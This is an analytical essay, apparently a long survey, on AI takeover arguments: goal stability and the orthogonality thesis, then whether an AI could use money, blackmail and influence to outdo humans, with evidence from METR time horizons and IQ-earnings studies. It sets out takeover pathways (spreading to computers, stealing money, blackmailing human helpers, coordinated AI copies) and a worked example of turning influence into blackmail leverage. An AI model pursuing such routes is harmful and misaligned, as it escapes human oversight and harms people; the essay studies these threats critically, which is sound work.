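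A system can also leave the frame its designers had in mind without reflecting. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung notes that video game systems frequently find exploits that collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. These systems need not have reflected on the purpose of games, since circling was an available action that scored well. Which frame a system is in therefore depends partly on what information it has and what actions it can take. Giving an agent an email account and a broad knowledge of people makes bribery available to it, which improving a Go engine's play would not do.

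### Does a sense of relevance require values?

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for a closer connection between wide frames and values. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of every option would never finish. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. The problem is worse outside chess. An agent that wanted to remove all obstacles to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, every way of dealing with each, and how the remedies interfere with one another.

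Heylighen argues that living things avoid this because evolution has given them many partly conflicting values that direct their attention. For example, a sound in the undergrowth makes an animal forget about food. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid it by learning from human writing what plausibly comes next, absorbing human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, and that an agent with one rigid goal could not be flexible enough for the real world.

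The calculation shows that no agent can search everything, but not that an agent needs many final goals to narrow its search. Chess programs face Heylighen's 10^88 sequences with the single goal of winning, and they beat every human player because they have good ways of estimating which positions are promising. An agent dealing with people would need far richer shortcuts of this kind, but these can narrow its options without giving it more final goals.

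Heylighen's point about language models is better, since a system trained on human writing is hardly a random draw from all possible minds. But he goes too far in putting the probability that such a model would suggest using human flesh for paperclips at zero. He also says that these models get their goals from users' prompts, so a model with a good sense of what is relevant could use it to pursue a goal that the user chose badly.

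### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon's paper appeared in July 2021. That September the mathematician Olle Häggström answered it in a draft, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

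The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a long-running dispute about whether adopting suitable means to one's ends is only a part of practical rationality or the whole of it. Häggström takes one side, and Müller and Cannon take the other. But Häggström doesn't need to be right about this. He needs only the narrower claim that wide knowledge and the ability to change frames can serve a fixed goal, and the general is an example of that.

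His reply to the Go program is more original. He distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so all of Müller and Cannon's ethical thoughts are weakly accessible to it. They may not all be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

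Häggström then argues that the ethical claims are false from the program's point of view. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans left the number of wins unchanged, the killing would have a utility of exactly zero. This version is a little too clever, because an agent that understood English would know that Müller and Cannon did not mean "fewer wins at Go". Häggström later gives a better version, in which the agent could accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not care.

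Häggström rules out two of the four ways to resist reflection. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, or it would not exceed people in every domain. It also cannot revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because he defines an AI system's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. He regards how often it would reflect on its final goals as an open question, and he defends the remaining possibility, that it would reflect on them but hardly ever revise them.

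Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because its goal has not changed yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. In a summary of his paper for general readers, Dung makes the same point with a football player who wants his team to win. If the player stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team he now wants to win.

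The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer is consistent, but it makes the goal stable by definition, and it can't show whether the AI systems people actually build will have goals of that kind.

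Häggström does allow exceptions. In his example, a more powerful AI captures the machine and offers it a choice. If the machine refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine agrees, its captor will maintain a heap the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing yields more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. He notes that a machine using a certain controversial decision theory might not give in.

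Häggström had already explored such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that each such combination is possible in some environment. Their cases refute only the strong thesis. In each case, the agent gives up its goal because doing so serves that goal, not because it discovers that the goal was silly.

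### Must an agent want to keep its goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler attack the step that Häggström relies on. They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it is not thereby failing to take the means to any goal it has. In an example that a critic simplified from theirs, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. It is hard to say when she was irrational, because she was working towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

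The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, since at that moment she still wanted a blue wall and knew she was giving up her chance of getting one. This seems right if her goal was for the wall to end up blue. If she only wanted to act on whatever goal she had at the time, the button wouldn't matter.

In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader put the difference in terms of two sums that an agent might try to make as large as possible:

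- Σ V₀(s_t) scores the state of the world at each time t by the goal the agent has now.
- Σ V_t(s_t) scores it by the goal the agent will have at time t.

Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips today. Tomorrow it can make ten more, or it can switch its goal tonight and bake ten cakes. If only paperclips count, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If each day's output is scored by the goal the machine has that day, both options score 20. A machine that used the second method would also have reason to switch to a very easy goal, such as leaving the oven off.

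Häggström's paperclip machine uses the first sum, so his conclusion about it stands. Southan replied in the discussion that the paper claims only that instrumental rationality would not forbid AI systems to drop their goals, not that they will do so, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. On either view, an agent can be extremely good at pursuing a goal while it has that goal.

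### If there are moral facts

Häggström takes seriously the objection to his own reasoning that there may be objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, the paperclip machine would discover that it was doing wrong and stop. His answer to Lindenfors would also become circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible.

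He is sceptical about the Tall Order but treats it as uncertain and does not claim to refute it. If the risk of catastrophe would be 10% with the Tall Order false and zero with it true, someone who gave it a 30% chance of being true should put the risk at 7%. The risk might be higher, because the correct morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might have reason to replace human brains with matter that produced pleasure more efficiently. He suggested keeping the Milky Way for humanity and converting the rest of the universe.

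The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. If an agent's goal changes as the agent reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that the agent could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle on only one. There may instead be a few dozen possible goals, some much better for people than others. Häggström leaves this open.

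Dung examines moral internalism, the part of the Tall Order that connects knowing with acting. It holds that anyone who sincerely judges that an action is right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

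He then argues that internalism would not protect anyone even if it were true. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and feel no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They would say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, because part of what makes a judgement moral is that it motivates. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the announcement was insincere.

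An internalist might object that an agent that really understood why killing is wrong would be motivated not to kill. But real understanding would then be harder to acquire, and we couldn't assume that an agent has it just because the agent is intelligent and gives the right answers in an ethics exam.

Dung also has to explain why people revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of eating. He also suggests that AI systems may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding certain results, and they can choose the reward separately from the system's skill. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world tasks whatever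 reward its developers chose. If it couldn't, wide competence would put some limits on a system's goals.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Soon after their paper appeared, Müller and Cannon invited criticism on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Müller, who posts there as VCM, stressed that they were not claiming that AI poses no existential risk. They had looked for the best argument that it does and tried without success to strengthen it.

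One reader objected to the first premise because most people who worry about AI say that it could escape human control, not that it definitely will. Müller agreed that he and Cannon had meant "definitely", and that the argument might not need it. He also offered a more formal version. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. There is such a prospect, so there is such a risk. This version is plainly valid, and the disagreement is now about whether one system could meet both conditions. This is an improvement because that question can't be settled by defining "intelligence".

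Another reader offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a purely mathematical agent that pursues a fixed reward across an enormous range of environments. Müller and Cannon had already said in the paper that AIXI cannot revise its reward, so they did not count it as a system that reasons about goals. The reader brought it up for that very reason, because AIXI is in theory very widely competent yet never examines its goal. It is weaker evidence about machines that anyone could build, because it needs far too much computation.

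To follow the Go program's thoughts from the inside, a third reader imagined learning that everyone he loved was in a secret prison, that the people around him were unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners would go free only if white won a certain game of Go. He would bribe whoever was playing black without hesitation, and "honourable" play would mean nothing to him. The story shows that a person with full powers of reflection could reason much as the program does. But it gives him an excellent moral reason to make white win, so it doesn't show that he could care about Go for its own sake.

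Müller conceded that instrumental intelligence was "somewhat under-defined" in the paper and that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another. He also acknowledged their assumption that the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. A reader pointed out that non-random results are not enough for safety, since AI systems might reflect and consistently conclude that humans were their oppressors.

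Müller's suggestion that purely instrumental intelligence "would be very limited" is the comment that bears most directly on ability. AlphaGo is very limited, but that is because it knows nothing about people and cannot contact them. The paper does not show that an agent with that knowledge and access would be bad at choosing whom to pay or what to say to them. If Müller and Cannon are right about reflection, such an agent might give up the goal of winning at Go and decide to cure malaria, but it would then need money and helpers, and it would be just as good at getting them.

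Their argument therefore challenges the assumption that a widely competent agent would keep a goal it had never examined. It gives no reason to think the agent would lack effective means. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

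## The argument that money and leverage would let an AI outdo any human

Müller and Cannon's imaginary Go program robs a bank so that it can bribe its opponent. Some of the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe use the same idea on a much larger scale. The AI system starts with no body, no authority and no friends, and makes up for this by paying, threatening and persuading people. The details vary, but most versions rely on something like the following argument:

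1. Most large outcomes come about through other people's actions.
2. An agent can obtain those actions through payment, threats or influence.
3. All three levers work through words and transfers of money, so an agent can use them without a body.
4. A capable enough AI system could acquire the money, secrets and trust that the levers require.
5. Such a system would also have advantages that no human has, such as being able to run as many copies at once.

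Conclusion: such a system could outdo any human at bringing about its goals.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Ord's pathway

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom picked out six skills that would be particularly important to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives the purpose of each:

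| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, getting people to do what it wants and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
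| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over the world |

An AI would earn money to pay people through economically productive work, and would influence them through social manipulation. It could also use hacking to get money and find secrets for blackmail.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI system that earned more than any bank would still fall short if the banks together earned more. By this standard, it is almost true by definition that a system with all six superpowers would outdo any human. It is harder to explain how a system could come to have even one. Bostrom answers that one skill can produce others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might build itself better social skills. This works only if a system can acquire social skills through research,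 without years of practice with real people.

Bostrom also argues that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger improvement before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be to us as a man is to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse. Davis is right that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. But his comparison leaves out money, blackmail and influence, which an elephant can't use on a mouse but an AI system could use on people, since AI systems can already write to them.

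In the Nautilus extract from his book, Ord describes a pathway in which an AI system spreads to other people's computers, steals money, and then gains human helpers by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Ord thinks the system would by then be as powerful as "a well-resourced criminal underworld", and much harder to get rid of. He offers this as a lower bound, since a system much cleverer than us might find a better route.

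He points out that human criminals have already done all of these things using just the internet. This is good evidence that each step is realistic, but it doesn't show that one agent could do them all in a row. Different criminals managed different steps, and we don't count the ones who failed. If there were five steps and an agent had an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five about a third of the time.

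Criminal underworlds also don't rule the world, so Ord's argument requires the system to increase its power again. He suggests it might do this in ways such as improving its own intelligence, developing new technologies and manipulating the leaders of major powers. No criminal has taken these steps using just the internet. Ord relies instead on the precedent of people of ordinary intelligence who acquired a substantial share of global power. But these people had armies and political parties, which an agent with an email account lacks.

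### Getting people to act

The premise that large outcomes come about through other people is true of nearly everything that firms and governments do, such as building railways. Exceptions include the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which one mathematician reportedly found with an AI model. The premise would become false in general if machines took over most physical work and an AI system could give them orders directly. That would not be reassuring, because the system would face fewer obstacles if it no longer had to pay or persuade anybody.

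Premise 2, that payment, threats or influence can obtain those actions, can be read weakly, as saying that an agent can get some people to do some things, which is obviously true. Read strongly, it says that an agent can get whichever actions its plan requires, which would be false if some essential actions were beyond all three levers. A planning officer might take a bribe to approve one garage. Bribing a whole planning department to approve a new airport is much harder, because hundreds of people have to cooperate for years, in public, and any of them can talk to a newspaper. They normally cooperate because they accept the department's authority. Influence can win authority, as in an election, but only for someone the rules allow to stand. The argument needs a premise between the weak and strong readings, and how strong it must be depends on the goal.

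Money, blackmail and influence work mostly through words and transfers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Most people would find this alarming, and he thinks we should find a large population of AI systems alarming for the same reason. He also notes that people can usually rent server time without appearing in person.

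Premise 3 would be false wherever people require physical presence, and they can start requiring it at any time. In the reading group's discussion of Bostrom, one reader worried about an AI trader that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another joked that the world would first close the stock markets and make buyers come to the trading floor and sign for their shares in blood to prove they were not robots. An agent can get things done through words and transfers only as far as other people's rules allow. It could send a human to sign on its behalf, but it would have to pay that person and trust them with the shares.

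### Turning one lever into another

An agent doesn't need to start with money, secrets and trust, because having one of them can help it get the others. Suppose an AI agent starts with only the ability to write about gardening, and its newsletter becomes popular. It sells advertising in the newsletter and uses the income to pay a reporter. The reporter finds out that a seed company has been mislabelling its tomatoes, which the company would pay a lot to keep quiet. The agent has used its influence to earn money, then used that money to gain leverage over the company.

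This makes premise 4 more plausible than it looks, because an agent needs only one of these levers to start with. But converting one lever into another takes time and can fail. Readers may leave when the advertising appears, and the reporter may publish the story herself. Some conversions also destroy what the agent already had. If it threatens the seed company, it risks legal action, and if the threat becomes public, it probably loses the readers who trusted it. An agent that used threats freely could easily end up with less influence than it started with.

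Karnofsky mentions that AI systems could recruit human allies by telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. Politicians who are ahead in the polls also use their expected power to attract support, and that support can help bring about the predicted win. But the promise doesn't work if people think the agent will lose, so it is not much use to an agent that is just starting out.

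An agent might also need very little cunning to acquire resources, because people might give it most of what it needs. Karnofsky expects that people would create huge numbers of AI systems and use them throughout the economy, including for high-level decisions at companies, because this would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organizations come to trust reliable systems also supports this possibility.

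The premise would be false if every way of gaining money or leverage required something the agent couldn't get, such as a legal identity, or if people could always take its resources away before it used them. The words "capable enough" make the premise hard to test. If an agent fails to keep a shop profitable, a defender of the premise can say it wasn't capable enough. To learn anything from such failures, we would need to specify in advance how capable an agent has to be, and at what.

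### Copies, speed, breadth and coordination

Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only human-level ability could take over through sheer numbers, whereas most earlier discussions of AI takeover had assumed a system far more intelligent than any human. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, he reasoned, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies.

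He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power such a system would need, and assumed that it would arrive around 2036. A FLOP is one basic arithmetical operation by a computer. The calculation goes as follows:

- Training the system takes about 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
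- Alternatively, it could run about 300 million copies for one year each.

The AI copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by over a hundred to one, and would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought they could then earn money and rent more computers, which might take their number into the billions.

The 2036 assumption is now mainly of historical interest, since developers didn't wait for a single enormous training run before putting AI systems to work. In October 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already run. It put the output of OpenAI's model GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the model would be equivalent to about 80 million people. But GPT-5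 used far more tokens than this to do a day's worth of human programming, which reduced the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and about 300 million.

Even 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people. The range is also so wide that Karnofsky's figure is at one end of it. Only his general point still holds, that copies are cheap once a system exists.

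More recent forecasts consider how fast AI copies would run as well as how many there would be. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in an essay that by about 2027 there would be enough computing power to run millions of instances at superhuman speed. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is also as much thinking as 50 million people do, but speed helps most when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof, while extra copies help when the work can be divided.

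Running many copies of an agent seems more useful than running one faster when the agent is using money, blackmail or influence. An agent that thinks 50 times faster than a landlord still has to wait until Monday for the landlord to reply, but a thousand copies can write to a thousand landlords.

Breadth means being good at many things at once. Few people know tax law, speak Portuguese and are good at calming angry customers, so a company usually has to hire three people to get all three skills. An AI system may have all three, and so would each of its copies. Coordination is a separate advantage that copies do not automatically have. Two copies talking to different customers do not know about each other's conversations unless somebody builds a way for them to share what they learn.

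It therefore matters what we are comparing with a human:

- One running instance is a single process working on a single task. It can be fast and broad, but it can't be in two conversations at once.
- Many copies are separate instances of the same model. They add numbers, and whether they work together depends on how people have set them up.
- An automated firm is an organization in which AI systems do all the work and all the management. It has a division of labour, a budget and a way to pass on what any copy learns.

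Patel describes such a firm in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He thinks people focus too much on how intelligent each AI system will be and too little on what systems can do together. A company could copy one brilliant engineer a million times. It could also copy a successful team, or even the chief executive, whose copies could review every product and answer every complaint. The company would also avoid the problem of employees who put their own interests first. A central system would take in what all the copies had learned, whereas people have to spend years teaching each other.

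This would remove an obstacle that limits human firms. Excellent companies don't copy themselves and take over every market, because nobody can copy their staff and habits. But Patel doesn't conclude that one automated firm would absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses are a slow but reliable check on them. He also expects the owners to have a worse problem, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know very little. He is only 25% confident in the general picture.

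Copying also has a drawback that Patel leaves out. If a swindler finds a story that fools one copy, it will probably fool the rest, whereas a thousand human clerks would differ in which stories fooled them.

An automated firm could have much of what a single AI instance lacks, such as a bank account, contracts and a legal identity. It would get these from the people who registered and financed it, so its success would be poor evidence of what intelligence can do without position.

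Premise 5 would be false if copies were too expensive to run in large numbers or if they interfered with each other. It also depends on premise 4, because copies run on servers that belong to somebody. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch the servers off, but replies that AI systems would probably find a way to secure others, for example by getting human allies to rent them. The system would then have to use levers such as money and influence to protect the same copies it needs to operate those levers.

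### How long a task AI agents can complete

Raising money or winning people's trust can take weeks of connected work. An agent that goes wrong after ten minutes won't get far with either, however many copies it has. The most widely used evidence on this comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

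METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

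The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

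Most of the tasks involve software and are tidier than ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges this and adds that agents do worse on messier tasks and when a person judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. The November update included some tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This limits the claim that AI is broadly capable, because deciding whom to trust or what to offer them is much more like these judgement tasks than like fixing a program.

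Agents also do less well in real jobs than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 13%. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below what the benchmarks would suggest.

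These results are compatible, because an agent that often manages a four-hour task may still fail at one short task in five. Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step plan will complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts. If ten copies try each step, and the agent can tell which of them succeeded, the chance of completing the plan rises to about 99%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

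The calculation also shows why checkable tasks suit AI systems so well. If nine programs crash and the tenth works, the agent can use the tenth, and the failures do no harm. An agent selling a newsletter can also fail many times without much harm, since most people ignore most advertisements. But ten copies of an agent can't each try a different threat on the same official and keep the one that works, because the official will remember the earlier threats and may already have called the police.

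METR's time-horizon measurements are strong evidence that agents can carry out long technical projects and that this ability is growing fast. They are only indirect evidence about whether agents can use money, blackmail or influence to get what they want, because hardly any of the tasks involve a person who can refuse.

### Four versions of the conclusion

The conclusion that an AI system could outdo any single human at achieving its goals is easy to confuse with the much stronger claims that it could outdo any organization, humanity acting together, or humans who use AI themselves.

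The premises apply most directly to the comparison with a single human. A sufficiently capable AI system could hold a thousand conversations at once, read a company's entire correspondence in an hour and make copies of itself, none of which a person can do. These would be large advantages if each started with an email account and £1,000. But "any human" includes the president of the United States, who starts with far more. As in the restaurant example, a skilled agent that starts poor may do worse than an unskilled one that starts rich. To outdo a president, the system would have to use the levers to catch up, so the claim about "any human" depends much more heavily on premise 4.

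Organizations already have many of the advantages in premise 5. A large company has thousands of people who work in parallel and know about different things, and it has a legal identity and a reputation. A supermarket chain can operate in a thousand places at once, so being able to do this would not set an AI system apart from organizations, even though no individual human can do it. To conclude that an AI system would outdo every organization, we would have to show that copies coordinate much better than employees do, and that this makes up for what the organization already owns. Patel gives reasons to expect better coordination, but they concern firms that also own assets.

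The claim about humanity as a whole needs further assumptions. Karnofsky explicitly stipulates that AI systems coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen next. This is a reasonable way to study the danger, but it doesn't argue that the systems would cooperate. The levers are also less useful here than they seem, because they work by getting some people to act, often against the interests of others. If everyone refused to deal with the system, it would have nobody to pay. In practice people are rarely so united, and the system might need only a few thousand helpers. The claim therefore depends on people staying divided, or on the system reaching a point where it no longer needs them.

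In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace disputes that superhuman AI systems would be able to overpower humanity. One reason for doubt is that the ability needed to do so changes over time. A system that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail in a later one, where people have more experience controlling AI systems and can use some of them to watch the others.

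The argument is therefore weakest against humans who use AI. Copies, speed and breadth are advantages over people who lack them, and anyone who can use the same model has them too. Karnofsky considers the objection that widespread access to AI would create a balance of power. He replies that this won't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. He is right if they would all take the same side, but that depends on their motives, which the five premises don't cover. If a shopkeeper's own AI system works for her, she can have it check which of the thousand suppliers who wrote to her this morning are real.

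## Whether more intelligent people achieve more

The cleverest people mostly aren't in charge of everyone else, as we might expect them to be if intelligence were enough to bring about outcomes. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that extreme power is even less related to skill at abstract thinking than to height. The Nordic countries are an unusually good place to test whether more intelligent people achieve more, because their armies gave most young men an intelligence test and the state kept records of their later earnings.

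The tests cover skills such as reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic. Instrumental intelligence is broader and would also include practical judgment, such as knowing when to stop arguing with someone.

### What a correlation of 0.25 means

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. It is negative if one falls as the other rises. Psychologists scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average.

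Suppose intelligence and income both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.25. A person with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average, so we would expect their income to be a quarter of a standard deviation above average. That is more than about 60% of people earn. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would earn more about 58% of the time.

The same correlation makes a bigger difference at the extremes. Someone with an IQ of 130 would have about a 3% chance of being among the top 1% of earners, compared with 0.8% for someone with an IQ of 100. Even so, the most intelligent person in a city of a million would probably be far from the richest. Our best guess is that almost 120,000 people would earn more. We should therefore expect the physicists to be absent from the palace even if extra intelligence helps everybody who has it.

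Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, give these correlations with intelligence:

| Outcome | Correlation | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 45 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Intelligence matters most in education, where much of the work resembles an intelligence test, and hardly matters in negotiation. The negotiation figure comes from only 862 people, so it could easily be too low. Still, it is more relevant than the education figure to whether an intelligent machine could get its way by talking to people.

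None of this proves that intelligence causes success. Well-off parents might give their children both better test scores and better jobs. But parents' income predicts a person's own income no better than intelligence does (also 0.20), and intelligence still predicts success when researchers compare people with similar parents. Universities and employers may also select people by their test scores, which would give high-scoring people opportunities that software with the same scores might not get.

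### Income without wealth

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) examined how IQ relates to income and to wealth in a long-running survey of American baby boomers. After adjusting for various other differences between people, Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with an extra $234 to $616 of income a year. At that rate, 15 points would be associated with roughly $3,500 to $9,200 a year. He found no statistically distinguishable link between IQ and wealth.

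Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure that plots 7,403 of the participants, shows a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and later income. This makes the result for wealth more surprising, since people with higher incomes can save more. The adjustments may explain some of the wealth result. If intelligence makes people rich mainly by getting them through university, comparing people with the same education will miss most of the effect. Keeping money may also require patience, luck and routine habits that have little to do with solving puzzles.

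### Are the top earners the cleverest?

The best-known evidence that the most intelligent people do not earn the most comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the army's compulsory test of cognitive ability. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed level at about one standard deviation above average, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quoted the researchers' conclusion that people on extraordinary wages are no more deserving than people who earn half as much. A statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023) attributed the highest wages largely to luck and social background.

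*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Marko Terviö, 2023) repeats the analysis with Finnish data. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost identical for the bottom 90% of earners. Above that, the Finnish line gets steeper while the Swedish one goes flat. The average Finn in the top 1% of earners scored at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

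Terviö could not explain the difference. He wondered whether some rich Swedes had taken their earnings as capital income, which wage records omit, or whether some future high earners in Sweden hadn't tried hard on the test. He and two colleagues later added Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country, and found the steep rise there too, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The plateau appears in only one of three neighbouring countries, so it would be unwise to base a theory of intelligence and power on it.

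The plateau that Keuschnigg and his colleagues found also concerns how clever rich people are. To judge what intelligence does for an agent, it is better to ask how earnings change with ability. Terviö looked at this as well, and found that average earnings in Finland rose with ability all the way up.

Still, the scores of high and low earners overlap a great deal. At least a quarter of the Finnish men at the 10th percentile of earnings scored as well as the typical man at the 80th. In the combined Finnish and Norwegian study, some men with high scores earned very little, but men with the lowest scores almost never became top earners. A low score seems to be a serious obstacle to becoming rich, even though a high score is far from a guarantee.

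### Chief executives and politicians

Income is only a rough guide to power, so it also helps to look at people who run companies. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the army records of 1.3 million Swedish men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. The typical head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which means about one man in six was at least as clever.

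The army also had psychologists interview the recruits and score them for qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These scores were better than the intelligence test at predicting who would become a chief executive. When Adams and her colleagues combined both scores with height, the typical large-company chief was in the top 5%. Yet more than 100 times as many other managers had a better combination and did not get such a job during the seven-year study. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of these chiefs' extra pay.

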